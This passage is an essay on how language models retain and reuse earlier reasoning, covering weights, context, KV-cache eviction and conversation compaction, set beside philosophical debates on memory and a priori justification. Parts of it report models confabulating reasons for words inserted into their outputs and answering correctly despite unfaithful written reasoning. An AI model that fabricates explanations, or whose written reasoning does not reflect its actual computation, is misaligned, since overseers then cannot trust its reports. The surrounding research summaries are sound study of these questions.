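
When a model answers a question about something that isn't in its context, it relies on its weights, which contain no separate entry for each document. Training adjusts the same numbers repeatedly over trillions of words of text, and the model recalls something by generating it.

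Oh and Linzen note that models can still reproduce long passages from their training data exactly, including the Declaration of Independence, and sometimes memorize a text after only a few exposures. They consider this long-term memory superhuman too. Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion words, while a typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million by age 12.

When training has left only a partial trace of a text, the model still generates something and fills the gaps with general knowledge. For example, when researchers trained Mistral 7B on a compressed version of Bartlett's ghost story, the model retold it with further distortions. In 2023, two New York lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, with plausible names and case numbers. Because the decisions never existed, this is closer to confabulation than to distorted memory,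 but the same process also produces correct citations.

Recall from weights is therefore probably the closer counterpart of human long-term memory. In both, traces of many experiences overlap, repetition strengthens them, and what is recalled depends on the cue and on what is typical. Oh and Linzen still expect one difference, which is that models spread their predictions less widely than people do. A reader who doesn't know that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo, for example, may find any plausible city somewhat predictable.

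A person's memory of step 3 in a task soon becomes part of the same long-term memory that holds everything else she knows, but a model never stores step 3 in its weights. At step 40, the person therefore has to recall step 3 with the kind of memory that a model uses only for what it learned in training.

The weights can still affect how a model uses its context. Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak describe a 2023 study in which models were told that the capital of Poland is London but still tended to name Warsaw, because the association from training was stronger. Something similar could happen in a proof that defines a familiar word in an unusual way. If step 3 defines "number" as a positive whole number, the model may have slipped back to the ordinary meaning by step 40, much as Bartlett's readers remembered canoes as boats.

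### What the scores can and can't show

Success in some of these tests is good evidence of retrieval. GPT-2 could not have guessed ten random nouns in the right order, so it must have used the first list. A correct answer about a step is weaker evidence if the model could have derived that step again.

Failure is harder to interpret than success, because a wrong answer could result from missing text, a search that found the wrong item, or a misunderstanding of the question. Results also depend on how the prompt is worded. De Langis and colleagues tried 30 versions of each prompt across five tasks, and sometimes the model that did better with one version did worse with another.

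Cao and colleagues acknowledge that similar results from people and models do not show that the two use similar processes. In *Towards a psychology of machines*, Ulakci et al. (2025) asked ChatGPT to rate how memorable it found confusing sentences such as "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", each of which followed either a fitting or an unfitting sentence. Its ratings matched the pattern in a memory test of 85 people. ChatGPT did not have to remember any of the sentences, so it could predict human memory without remembering as people do.

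Vaidya and colleagues traced GPT-2's near-perfect repetition to induction heads by examining where the model's attention went. They then tested this explanation by changing the attention. Scores alone could not have identified induction heads as the source.

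## What happens when a model's reasoning is altered, compressed or handed over

Researchers can change a language model's record of its reasoning and see what the model does next. They can edit the words of one step, alter the stored vectors behind those words, or give a partly finished chain of reasoning to another model. Nobody can change a person's memory this precisely. Companies that run language models also change these records, mostly to save space, by deleting cached vectors or replacing a long session with a summary.

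### The whiteboard argument

*State over Tokens*, by Mosh Levy and colleagues, compares a model to someone solving a problem on a whiteboard who loses all memory of her work every ten seconds. In each interval she can read the board and add one word. She would write down intermediate results to use later, perhaps in abbreviations that only she understood, and would do much of the arithmetic in her head without writing it down.

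To put this formally, let Sₖ be the text after k rounds and M(Sₖ) the token the model produces from it. Then

Sₖ₊₁ = Sₖ ⊕ M(Sₖ),

where ⊕ means adding the token to the end of the text. Each round receives only Sₖ, so Levy and colleagues conclude that the tokens are the sole carrier of information from one round to the next. They regard the key-value cache as only a way to save time. They also think "scratchpad" is a misleading name for the written steps, because a person uses a scratchpad to supplement her memory, while a model has no other memory of the work.

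The tokens can do this job without describing the computation that produced them. Levy and colleagues give the example of a program that lists the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, ...). The program calculates each number from the earlier ones, so it needs the list, but the list doesn't show the formula. The program would work just as well if it added 10 to every number it wrote and subtracted 10 whenever it read one. Its list would then begin 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which would mislead anyone who didn't know about the added 10. A model's written steps could work like this, but we would need experiments to find out whether they do.

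If a model relies on its written reasoning, changing that reasoning should change its answer. In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic added mistakes to models' written reasoning and let the models continue. The mistakes changed the final answer much more often on some tasks than on others. Other researchers have trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly.

When a mistake inserted into a model's reasoning doesn't change its answer, the model may have noticed and corrected the mistake, or it may never have used the altered step. To tell which happened, researchers have to look at what information the model uses internally.

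### Two accounts of what persists

Beckmann and Butlin treat the cache as much more important than Levy and colleagues do. When Llama 3 70B processes the 101st token of a text, it can read 64,000 pairs of keys and values from the first 100 tokens, including the results of processing that never appears in the text.

The two accounts are compatible, because the same model computes the same cache whenever it processes the same text. Levy and colleagues describe where the information comes from, and Beckmann and Butlin describe the form in which the model uses it. But Levy and colleagues' account assumes that the complete text is still available. If some of the text has been removed, the cache can hold information that the remaining text doesn't, as the secret-code experiment with sliding windows showed.

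In ordinary use the text and the vectors always match, so their effects are hard to separate. Researchers can separate them by changing the vectors while leaving the text unchanged.

### Planning a rhyme

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers looked for features, which are directions in the model's vectors that correspond to particular concepts. They found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

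The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature, and the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, with different words in the middle. In a sample of 25 poems, they added a feature for a new final word, either "rabbit" or "green", and the model ended its line with that word 70 percent of the time. In one poem, they tried the same kind of change at different tokens, and it worked only at the line break. The text of the first line stayed the same, so the change in the second line must have come from the vectors.

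The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, although their method may have missed some. Later studies suggest that this kind of planning varies widely between models. *What's the plan?* (2026) tests many models by adding vectors that favour a particular rhyme. Adding such a vector at the line break changes the rhyme in Gemma 2 9B but not in Llama 3.1 8B. One feature in Gemma responds to words that rhyme with "night" and to the line break after a first line that ends in such a word. It doesn't respond to the line break after the second line, when there is no rhyme left to plan.

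*Where's the Plan?* distinguishes information that is present at the line break from information that the model uses. In all three model families it covers, researchers could read the coming rhyme from the vectors at the line break, and the signal was clearer in larger models. But only Gemma 3 27B relied on that signal, while the other models continued to use the rhyme word at the end of the first line. Around layer 30, Gemma 3 27B switches from relying on the rhyme word to relying on the line break, and five attention heads account for about 90 percent of the effect.

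*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* sets a stricter standard for planning. The model must represent a later word, and that representation must affect both that word and the words that prepare for it. For example, a model that is going to write "accountant" should write "an" rather than "a" before it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. When writing couplets, models often identify a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead.

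A model working on a proof might similarly represent at step 3 that it will need "n is even" for the last case, without writing this down. The rhyme experiments suggest that this is possible in principle, but the plans in them last for less than a dozen words, and step 40 is 900 tokens away.

### A word the model didn't choose

Stored vectors can also affect whether a model accepts a word as its own. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the first word that came to mind. He then inserted a random word, such as "bread", as the model's answer, and asked in the next turn whether the model had meant to say it. The models typically said it was an accident.

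Lindsey then repeated the conversation with the same words, but added a vector for "bread" to the model's activations while it processed the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 became more likely to say that it had intended the answer. It sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. In one case, it noticed that its explanation was bizarre and withdrew it.

He tested 50 pairs of sentences and inserted words. As a control, he added the vector for an unrelated word, to check that the effect depended on matching the inserted word. Adding the matching vector after the answer, during the follow-up question, did not make the model more willing to accept the word. The effect was strongest a little over halfway through the model's layers. It was clearest in Opus 4 and 4.1, and many other Claude models showed it to a lesser degree.

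In a separate test, Lindsey told models that he might add a concept to their activations and asked whether they noticed one. With the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. The models in public use almost never reported a concept when he had not added one, so their reports were informative, even though they usually missed the change.

The model may have judged the inserted word by comparing it with a stored intention, or by working out again what it would have said, using its altered record of the sentence. Lindsey describes these as two ends of a range, and the added vector could lead to a wrong judgement in either case. The experiment does show that the model's judgement depends on more than the written conversation.

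*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026), a later study of open models, gives some support to the second possibility. It found that swapping only the cached entries for the user's message could change whether a model said that someone else had written its answer. The mechanism behind this judgement became active only just before the model had to give it. Apparently the model does not track which words are its own as it writes but judges from the stored record when asked, so its answer is a reconstruction even though the record is exact.

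People in the choice blindness experiments also explained choices they had not made. The researchers changed the photograph but not the person's memory, whereas Lindsey changed the record.

The wording of the question matters for models as well. In *Latent Introspection*, researchers added a concept to a model's earlier context, then asked about it. The model reported no change, although its internal vectors contained clear signs of one, which weakened in the final layers. A model's denial is therefore poor evidence that its record is intact. When the prompt included accurate information about how models can introspect, detection rose from 0.3 percent to 39.9 percent, while false alarms increased by only 0.6 percent.

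### Giving half a proof to another model

When one model continues another's work, it receives the text but not the first model's cache. If the second model does well, the text must have contained much of the information that mattered.

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, tested this with problems from the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition. Part of a solution can make such problems much easier. A 1989 problem asks for the square root of 31 × 30 × 29 × 28 + 1. Most people would find this laborious by hand unless they know that

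n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)².

With n = 28, the answer is 784 + 84 + 1, or 869.

Researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B the beginning of a chain of thought from Qwen3-32B, a model about fifty times larger. As little as 20 percent of the chain improved the smaller model's accuracy substantially, and it solved problems it could not solve alone. Chains from GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with a quite different style, also helped, but less than chains from Qwen models. Two older Qwen models improved in the same way when given the start of a clean, finished solution instead of exploratory reasoning.

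The size of the fragment is a poor guide to how much it helps, because some steps matter far more than others. Bachmann and colleagues stopped a chain of reasoning at various points, let the model finish it 128 times from each point, and counted the correct answers. Among chains that reached the right answer, the chance of success rose steadily in only 15 to 45 percent, depending on the model. In many others, it jumped after a single step or fell when the model followed an unhelpful idea. Sometimes it stayed near zero until the end, when the model guessed correctly. A weaker model that receives the decisive step can succeed without following the rest of the stronger model's reasoning.

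G. and Lindsey found that five large models were each more certain about the next token when reading their own answers than when reading another model's. They gave each model its own and the others' answers to the same 20 prompts and measured the entropy of its predictions, or how uncertain it was about each next token. In models with around 70 billion weights, entropy was 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) higher on other models' answers, which is equivalent to choosing among 10 to 50 percent more equally likely tokens. Models with about 2 billion weights showed essentially no difference, and neither did a large model that had not yet been trained to act as an assistant.

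Changing models could have a larger effect on plans that the text doesn't mention. Beckmann and Butlin imagine a switch halfway through the carrot couplet, just after "His hunger". The new model receives those two words but has to build its own cache and form its own plan, so it might write "His hunger grew into a lifelong habit". They report no measurements of how often such a switch would change the ending.

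The rhyme would probably survive the switch, since "grab it" is still in the text. According to *Where's the Plan?*, most of the models it covers read the rhyme word directly anyway. If the same model rebuilt its own cache, it would also recover the plan for "rabbit", because it formed that plan at the line break from text that hasn't changed.

If another model took over the proof at step 20, it could still use "n is even", but it might not share the first model's unwritten plan for using it and might finish the proof differently. Whether one reasoner or two produced the proof is a separate question.

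### Deleting entries from the cache

Some systems save memory by deleting the cache entries that seem least important. The full text usually still exists, but the model can no longer read the deleted parts directly. Developers have to decide which entries to keep before they know what the model will need.

In *Hold Onto That Thought*, Liu, Palnitkar and colleagues (2025) measured how much this lowers performance on reasoning tasks. They limited the cache to between 128 and 512 entries, although the reasoning could run to thousands of tokens. At 25 tokens per step, 128 entries would hold about five of the forty steps in the proof. The table gives their results for one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, on school word problems (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (MATH-500).

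| Which entries the system keeps | GSM8K, 128 entries | GSM8K, 512 entries | MATH-500, 128 entries | MATH-500, 512 entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of them, with no limit | 70% | 70% | 46% | 46% |
| Those that recent tokens attend to most (SnapKV, adapted) | 72% | 72% | 42% | 41% |
| Recent ones, and those with the most attention so far (H2O) | 37% | 61% | 20% | 36% |
| The first few and the most recent (StreamingLLM) | 6% | 56% | 3% | 29% |
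| Those with the shortest keys (KNorm) | 0% | 28% | 0% | 6% |

The best method barely lowered the model's score, while the worst made the model useless. Liu and colleagues used samples of 100 questions from each dataset, so a difference of two or three points means little. The method in the second row of the table regularly updates which entries to keep as the model writes, based on attention from the latest tokens. That may explain why it did so well with so few entries.

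A smaller cache did not always save time, because some models wrote longer chains of thought when they had less cache. They may have been rederiving what the system had deleted, as a mathematician without notes would, but the extra text could also have come from losing track of the problem.

Attention is a less reliable guide to what to keep when a result becomes useful only much later. *StepKV* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents, which are models that alternate between reasoning and using tools such as a search engine. An agent may find a fact early, ignore it for several steps and then need it to interpret another fact. A method that keeps whatever has received the most attention may have deleted it by then. Step 3 of the proof could be lost in the same way, because the model may not need it again until step 40.

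HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from more than one source. Qwen2.5-7B gave exactly the right answer to 26.4 percent of them with its full cache. Under H2O, this fell to 12 percent with half of the cache and 1.5 percent with a fifth. Feng and colleagues' method scores each completed step highly if it returned new and usable information, and raises the score if later steps come back to that information. Using this method, the model answered 23.2 percent of questions correctly with half of its cache and 18.1 percent with a fifth.

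They also removed whole steps to see which ones mattered. Removing the step just before the current one lowered accuracy the most. Keeping only the two latest steps also lowered accuracy, so the agents were still using older results.

However, deleting part of the record can improve a model's reasoning. On BrowseComp-Plus, where an agent's history can exceed 100,000 tokens, Feng and colleagues' method did better than keeping the full cache. They suggest that redundant text had interfered with later reasoning, which fits the earlier finding that similar items in the context make retrieval harder.

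A deleted entry can still influence the model through later entries, as the secret code did. If step 10 attended to step 3 before the deletion, the model might recover "n is even" at step 40 from the vectors at step 10, but it couldn't check this against the deleted entry.

### Moving a conversation to another server

When a conversation moves to another server, the system usually rebuilds the cache from the text, which takes up far less space than the cache. Kfir and Kfir estimate that a year of conversations with an assistant, at 30,000 tokens a day, would take up about 49 megabytes as text and between 0.34 and 3.6 terabytes as caches with most of the model designs they consider.

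The rounding differences between the old cache and the new one can depend on details such as which other requests the server is handling at the same time. Kfir and Kfir therefore recommend testing whether two caches are close enough instead of assuming that they match.

These rounding differences are tiny, but they can grow. If "even" and "odd" are almost exactly tied as the next token, a rounding difference could decide which one the model writes, and everything after that would build on a different word. In 2025 Jiayi Yuan and colleagues showed that this happens even when the system always picks the most probable token. With a small DeepSeek reasoning model, changing the type or number of processors, or how many requests they handled together, altered accuracy by up to 9 percent and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens.

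None of this changes what the model has already written. After a move, step 3 still reads "n is even", and the model's representation of it is almost certainly the same for practical purposes. Only later steps might differ, and they could have differed without the move, because systems normally choose tokens partly at random.

### Summaries and discarded reasoning

Many tasks now involve more text than a model's context can hold, as may happen when an agent works on a large program for a day. *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 218 papers on memory for agents and found a shift from simple, fixed methods to systems that select, summarize and forget. Researchers increasingly use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour, to train models to manage their own context.

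Developers have put similar methods into products. In September 2025, Anthropic described what its programming tool, Claude Code, does when a conversation nears its context limit. The model writes a summary that keeps design decisions and unsolved problems, then continues from that summary and the five files it used most recently. Anthropic called this compaction and warned that an overly aggressive summary can lose details whose importance becomes clear only later. In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a model trained to compact its own history so that it could work on one task over millions of tokens.

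Other designs, several of which Kfir and Kfir compare, differ in whether they keep the original conversation. MemGPT summarizes older messages, then summarizes the summaries, but keeps the originals in a store that the model can search. Mem0 extracts facts from a conversation and keeps those in place of the dialogue, so the exact wording and the reasons behind a decision can be lost.

Compressing a conversation history can make a model's answers about it less accurate. In one comparison that Kfir and Kfir cite, GPT-4o correctly answered 91.8 percent of 97 questions about past conversations when it could read the full history. ChatGPT, which used the same model with its own memory feature, answered 57.7 percent correctly. It often recorded the relevant information at first and then altered it while compressing the history. Coze, another commercial assistant, scored 33 percent, mostly because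 it had failed to record information from some sessions.

Other comparisons are closer, and in some the model with the full history does worse. In a test by Mem0's developers, a model with the full history scored 72.9 and their own system scored 66.9. Zep's developers report that their system, which retrieves selected information, beat a model reading a full history of about 115,000 tokens. The first comparison also found that extracted facts helped with questions that draw on several conversations. All of these tests compare whole systems, so they can't show how much of the difference comes from summarizing. Their questions are also about past conversations, and missing details may do more harm in a proof than in a conversation.

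When a model summarizes its reasoning, it comes much closer to reconstructive recall, because it writes new text from the old, guided by what seems important at the time. If it shortens "n is even, provided that n is greater than 2" to "n is even", and the original is gone, it will read only the simpler claim in every later step. Unlike a person, who may reconstruct a step each time she thinks of it, the model reconstructs it once and can then reread the exact summary until it writes the next one.

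Some systems discard the reasoning and keep the answers. In DeepSeek's original interface for its R1 model, each new turn included the model's earlier answers but left out its chains of thought. OpenAI's 2025 guide to its reasoning models described a similar practice between turns. Anthropic also used to remove earlier reasoning by default, but according to its documentation, this changed in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which keeps the reasoning in context.

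When the system discards the text of the reasoning and rebuilds the cache from what is left, the traces of that reasoning in the cache are lost too. Suppose the model has proved the theorem and the system has dropped its chain of thought. If the user then asks why n is even, and the answer didn't explain it, the model has to work out a reason from the problem and its own conclusion. It may find the same reason as before or a different one that fits equally well, but it can't tell which because it has no record of the original reasoning.

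## Whether the contrast matters for justification

If its record is intact, a model at step 40 reads exactly what it wrote at step 3, while a person working without notes usually has to rebuild an earlier step from memory. This difference may not make the model's result better justified. Philosophers have argued since the 1990s about whether rebuilding affects the justification of a human proof, and their positions have quite different implications for a model. They were writing about people, so applying their views to a model takes some extrapolation.

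### Using memory without arguing from it

Burge's argument depends on the difference between relying on memory and using premises about memory. If relying on memory meant using a premise about it, even a two-step inference would need such a premise. Only experience could support that premise, so no reasoning would be a priori.

Matthen accepts this part of the view and suggests comparing memory to rules of deduction. A proof follows such rules without listing them as premises, and a reasoner may likewise be allowed to use what she remembers without first asserting that she remembers it.

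In a 2003 paper that Matthen quotes, Burge writes that inference presupposes that a reasoner can invoke an earlier step again "with unchanged warrant". If the prover had good reason at step 3 to accept that n is even, she has the same reason at step 40. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, explains that memory of this kind adds no warrant of its own and passes on whatever kind it receives, or none if it malfunctions. The warrant for step 3 is therefore still a priori at step 40 if the step was pure arithmetic, and still empirical if it came from counting the chairs in a room.

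The prover doesn't have to show that her memory works. As Graham describes Burge's account, a belief has warrant if it comes from the normal use of an ability that is reliable in normal conditions. Such a belief can still be false, even in mathematics.

### Forgotten reasons

In *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, Christensen and Kornblith describe Annie, who believes Pythagoras's theorem because she remembers it. She no longer knows whether she once saw a proof, took her teacher's word for it, or believed another student after deciding that he wasn't lying.

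Suppose that Annie's belief is not a priori even if she once proved the theorem. Then relying on memory does prevent a belief from being justified a priori, contrary to what Burge says. Suppose instead that it is a priori simply because memory now supplies it. Then her beliefs about where she lives and who George Washington was are a priori too, since memory also supplies those. The remaining option is that the answer depends on how she learned the theorem. Two people could then have all the same beliefs, reasons and memories today, but only one of them would be justified a priori, because of something that happened 20 years ago.

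Christensen and Kornblith admit that some philosophers will accept this last result, and Burge does. His reply, *Interlocution, perception, and memory* (1997), set out to clarify and develop his earlier argument. According to Graham, Burge maintains there that a remembered belief keeps its original kind of warrant. Many philosophers hold some version of this view. Frise (2017), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, calls it an unchallenged orthodoxy and argues against it, partly using cognitive psychology.

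A model with its whole chain of thought in context still has the argument for step 3 next to the result, so it is not in Annie's position. A model that continues from a summary may well be in her position if the summary keeps the result but drops the argument.

### Sophie and Sam

Christensen and Kornblith's other objection comes from psychology. A person's background beliefs affect how she takes in, stores and retrieves information. A memory persists partly because of its inferential connections with her other beliefs. If she got those beliefs from experience, they argue, then some of the justification that the memory provides comes from experience too.

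A defender of Burge could compare the background beliefs to a diagram in geometry. Someone may need the diagram to grasp a theorem, but it isn't her evidence. If she learned she had hallucinated the diagram, she would be no less justified in believing the theorem. Christensen and Kornblith use two imaginary people to argue that background beliefs play a larger role than the diagram does.

Sophie believes that the Vikings came to North America before Columbus. She originally had good reasons, but she has forgotten them. She still remembers the fact only because it connects with other things she believes about the Vikings, which she learned in an excellent course. Her belief seems justified.

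Sam believes the same thing. Like the first believer, he once had good reasons and has forgotten them, and he remembers the fact only because it connects with his other beliefs about the Vikings. But most of those other beliefs come from a book by a charismatic crackpot, which claims that the Vikings invented the electric light bulb and discovered the polio vaccine. Sam rereads it often and believes it uncritically. The book takes no position on whether the Vikings preceded Columbus, so he didn't get that belief from it, but without the book he would have forgotten the fact long ago. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sam's belief is not justified.

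The two cases differ only in the beliefs that sustain the memory, so whether those beliefs are justified seems to matter. Christensen and Kornblith argue that if it does, it should also matter whether the justification is empirical.

Someone might object that Sam's memory does justify his belief, but that his irrational beliefs undermine this justification. The paper answers that nothing in the book casts doubt on the Vikings' arrival before Columbus or on Sam's memory, which may be excellent.

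The argument depends on Sam being unjustified, which is not obvious. He learned a fact for good reasons and has kept it accurately. A follower of Burge could say that the book, like a string tied around his finger, explains why he still has the belief but is not part of his reason for it.

The objection is also limited in scope. Suppose the prover remembers that n is even only because she pictures n as the number of players at a chess tournament, who sit in pairs. On Christensen and Kornblith's view, her justification is partly empirical, but she may still be fully justified. They also allow that a priori reasoning over time is possible in principle. How much of it people manage is an empirical question, which is hard to answer because we have little access to the inferences involved in our own remembering.

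### What memory keeps

Matthen questions whether memory keeps the thought itself. In his example, he has been away from Vancouver and believes that Rob Feenie is the executive chef of a restaurant there. A friend tells him that someone else now has the job. Matthen forgets nothing, but he now believes that Feenie used to be the chef. He argues that a memory trace has stayed the same, and that he can construct either belief from it, depending on what else he knows. The original warrant doesn't survive intact either, since he also needs to know whether things have changed.

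Mathematical truths don't go out of date, but Matthen thinks that even someone who remembers that 7 + 5 = 12 has to update it. The update takes into account that arithmetical sentences always express the same proposition. This adds very little, and he grants that his thesis may be only a small correction to Burge's view of justification.

Matthen thinks the short-term buffer may cover grasping a proof. The same buffer explains how someone saying the last sound of her name is still aware of the first. He gives it no fixed length, because he thinks it lasts as long as the act it belongs to. A three-line proof might fit, but it is hard to believe that half an hour of work would.

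Updating matters more in proofs than the example of 7 + 5 suggests. If a prover assumes at step 17 that n is odd and drops the assumption at step 20, she can use "n is odd" at step 18 but not at step 40. By then she should remember only that she once assumed it. A model has to make the same adjustment, because it doesn't happen automatically when the context is stored exactly.

Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, agrees with Burge that memory preserves content but argues that his defenders need to specify a mechanism. She proposes one that she calls anaphoric thinking. In language, anaphora is the way a word such as "it" takes its reference from an earlier phrase. In "Let n be the number of edges. It is even", a reader doesn't have to work out from scratch which number "it" means. Lawlor suggests that a thought can pick up the content of an earlier one in a similar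 way, and that this is a basic feature of the mind that doesn't require pronoun-like symbols. If so, the prover at step 40 needs no extra premise to connect her thought with step 3.

Attention is a plausible candidate for such a mechanism in a model. When the model writes "n" at step 40, attention heads can link it to the "n" at step 3 and read what is stored there. This preserves the content only if they link to the right "n".

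Salvaggio, in *The Justification of Reconstructive and Reproductive Memory Beliefs*, accepts that memory sometimes keeps a belief and sometimes builds one, and gives a separate condition for each:

- If memory reproduces a belief, the belief is justified if the person was justified in holding it when she stored it.
- If memory reconstructs a belief, it is justified if she is justified, at the time of reconstruction, in every belief that goes into it.

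In both cases, the process must usually produce true beliefs when it starts from true ones. Salvaggio might reconstruct a memory that there was a book on her desk last Thursday from her beliefs that she usually leaves books there and that Thursday was a typical day. Her memory belief is justified only if both of those beliefs are. She compares this to Agatha Christie's detective Miss Marple, who needs justified evidence and background beliefs to be justified in concluding that the butler did it.

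On this view, Sam's belief that the Vikings came first is justified if his memory has simply kept it, because he had good reasons when he stored it, but not if he rebuilds it from what the crackpot taught him. Likewise, a prover can be justified whether she has kept "n is even" or rebuilt it, but if she rebuilt it, the pieces she used have to be good.

### The case for exact retention

Burge presupposes that a step is unchanged when a reasoner uses it again. A model with a full record of its reasoning comes closer to this than anyone working from memory. Its later reasoning can't alter the record of an earlier step, whereas a person working through a proof from memory may lose a condition without noticing.

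Christensen and Kornblith's objection also loses some of its force, because background beliefs play no part in how an ordinary transformer stores its record. Even if a model had learned everything it knows from Sam's crackpot, the words of step 3 would stay in its context.

But Burge presupposes unchanged warrant, which unchanged text doesn't guarantee. A printed book, for example, preserves its sentences exactly but has no beliefs. For a model to preserve warrant, step 3 must have had some warrant when the model wrote it. The model must also use step 3 as the same thought at step 40, and only if it is still in force.

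People may also come closer to Burge's requirement than the best-known memory experiments suggest, because most of those experiments tested memory for stories, scenes and events. According to Salvaggio, the dominant view in psychology is that many such memories are reconstructive, while memory for facts is reproductive. If people normally retain facts such as "n is even" unchanged, then a person and a model both satisfy Burge's presupposition, though the model does so more reliably.

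This answers Bartlett's experiments better than it answers the philosophers. Sophie and Sam remember a fact, and their other beliefs still help sustain it. Matthen also intends his account of traces to cover facts. And people often remember a conclusion but forget the reasons for it. The two kinds of memory are therefore probably most alike for short results that the prover knows she will need, and least alike for long conditions and the arguments behind them.

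### Memory or notes

Rereading a record may not be remembering. In *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?*, Barnett describes a detective who concludes from his clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later he tells the chief of police his conclusion without thinking of the clues. The detective's justification still depends on whether the clues were good. The chief doesn't know the clues, so his justification depends on his reasons for trusting the detective.

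Years later, the detective has forgotten the whole case and reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Barnett argues that the detective is now in the same position as the chief. The diary gives him testimony from his former self, and he needs some basis for trusting it.

Barnett thinks ordinary memory differs from reading a diary. Suppose you formed one belief on Monday for good reasons and another on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions but don't think about the reasons, although you haven't forgotten them. Barnett holds that only Monday's belief is justified. Now suppose you had forgotten both beliefs and found them in a diary, where you read the conclusions but not the reasons written with them. You would have no grounds for trusting one entry more than the other, so it would be irrational to believe only one. The two beliefs would be equally justified, however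 good or bad the original reasons were.

According to Barnett, the difference lies in why the person holds the belief now. Memory maintains a belief together with the reasons for it. Someone who reads a forgotten conclusion in a diary forms a new belief, and her reason is that she found it written there.

A chain of thought looks a lot like a diary. If the comparison is right, step 40 rests on the fact that step 3 appears in the context, and on whatever basis the model has for trusting its earlier output, rather than directly on the argument for step 3. Burge wanted to keep this kind of premise about the past out of proofs.

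In 1993, Burge could have replied that this was not a problem, because he thought that testimony could sometimes give a priori knowledge. In Graham's example, someone who learns from a mathematician that 65,537 is prime could know it a priori without seeing a proof. But Graham reports that by 2011 Burge had changed his mind and held that warrant from testimony is always empirical. On his account, any empirical contribution makes the overall warrant empirical. So if the context is testimony, no model can establish a theorem a priori through a chain of thought, although a person who does the same proof in her head can. A mathematician who relies on her notes would be in the same position as the model, so the objection would apply to much of human mathematics too.

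Philosophers disagree about whether testimony passes on the speaker's reasons. *Preserving Reasons* (Longworth 2021) defends the view that a listener can believe what she hears for the speaker's own reasons. If so, the argument for step 3 could still support step 40 even if the model is only reading testimony.

The comparison with a diary is also imperfect. The detective has to find his diary and open it, while every forward pass receives the whole context as input. In Barnett's example, the reader doesn't look at the reasons written with the conclusions. But a model's input at step 40 includes both the result of step 3 and the argument for it, though attention may give the argument very little weight.

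Some philosophers count certain notebooks as part of the mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, who has memory loss and relies on a notebook for everything he needs to know. They argued that Otto believes what is in the notebook even before he looks it up. Barnett doubts this, but accepts that if the notebook is part of Otto's mind, then the reasons recorded in it are his reasons, and using it is like using memory. A model depends on its context at least as much as Otto does on his notebook, because the context is its only record of the work.

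The philosopher John Pollock drew the boundary more narrowly, holding that a person's reasons at any moment include only what she is thinking then. Since people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, someone who finishes a long proof no longer has its early premises among her reasons. She has only the latest steps and the fact that she seems to remember the others. Barnett rejects this view as well, because it would mean that a person's reasons change whenever her attention moves. But if Pollock were right, the prover would also be relying on something like a diary, and would have no advantage over the model.

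The stored vectors fit the diary comparison less well than the text does. Burge imagined creatures who receive each other's assertions directly, through a reliable causal route into the understanding, without seeing or hearing words. Graham quotes him as still holding in 2011 that such creatures could gain knowledge this way, and that their senses would play no part in justifying it. A model reading its cache resembles these creatures more than it resembles someone reading a page, because the cache holds results the model has already computed. But a system can delete the cache and rebuild it from the text, and it would be odd if that changed whether the model's conclusion was justified.

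Calling the context "notes" is therefore not enough to weaken the model's justification. Anyone making this objection also has to show that the notes are outside whatever is doing the reasoning, and Barnett's argument covers that boundary only for people.

### Background knowledge in the weights

Background knowledge affects how a model reads its stored record, although it can't alter the record itself. The model's weights come from training on text that is largely about the world rather than mathematics, and they shape both how the model encodes step 3 and how it searches for that step at step 40. Information that ultimately comes from human experience therefore influences encoding and retrieval, two of the three stages that Christensen and Kornblith discuss, so their objection applies to models at those two stages but not at storage.

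Burge's supporters can reply that people also learn arithmetic through experience, by counting things and listening to teachers, and on the traditional view this doesn't make arithmetic empirical. Experience enables people to understand a proof without becoming part of the evidence for it. Training might likewise be only how a model acquires the concept of an even number.

The disagreement is clearer in a version of Sophie and Sam with two models that read step 3 equally well. One learned about numbers from good textbooks, and the other from a numerologist whose books are mostly nonsense but happen to treat even numbers correctly. Christensen and Kornblith would presumably judge the numerologist's model as they judge Sam. On Burge's account, warrant depends on whether each model reads such steps reliably in normal conditions, so both could have it.

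But Sam has beliefs about the Vikings, and the objection concerns his inferences from them. The numerologist's model stores everything it has learned in the same set of weights, and it is unclear whether anything in them counts as a belief that could be justified or unjustified. Salvaggio leaves a similar question open about human memory traces, but says that if traces have belief-like content, their justification has to count too.

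A model's weights sometimes clearly do more than help it understand. For example, models told that Poland's capital is London still tended to answer "Warsaw". A model or person who went back to a word's usual meaning after a proof had redefined it would likewise be relying on background knowledge instead of the proof's definition. Christensen and Kornblith's objection is strong in such cases, for both people and models, but it is much weaker when background knowledge only helps the reasoner understand a step correctly.

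### A sign error at step 12

These disagreements have practical consequences when an early step is wrong. Suppose that at step 12 of a long argument, the reasoner expands a square and writes

(a − b)² = a² − 2ab − b²,

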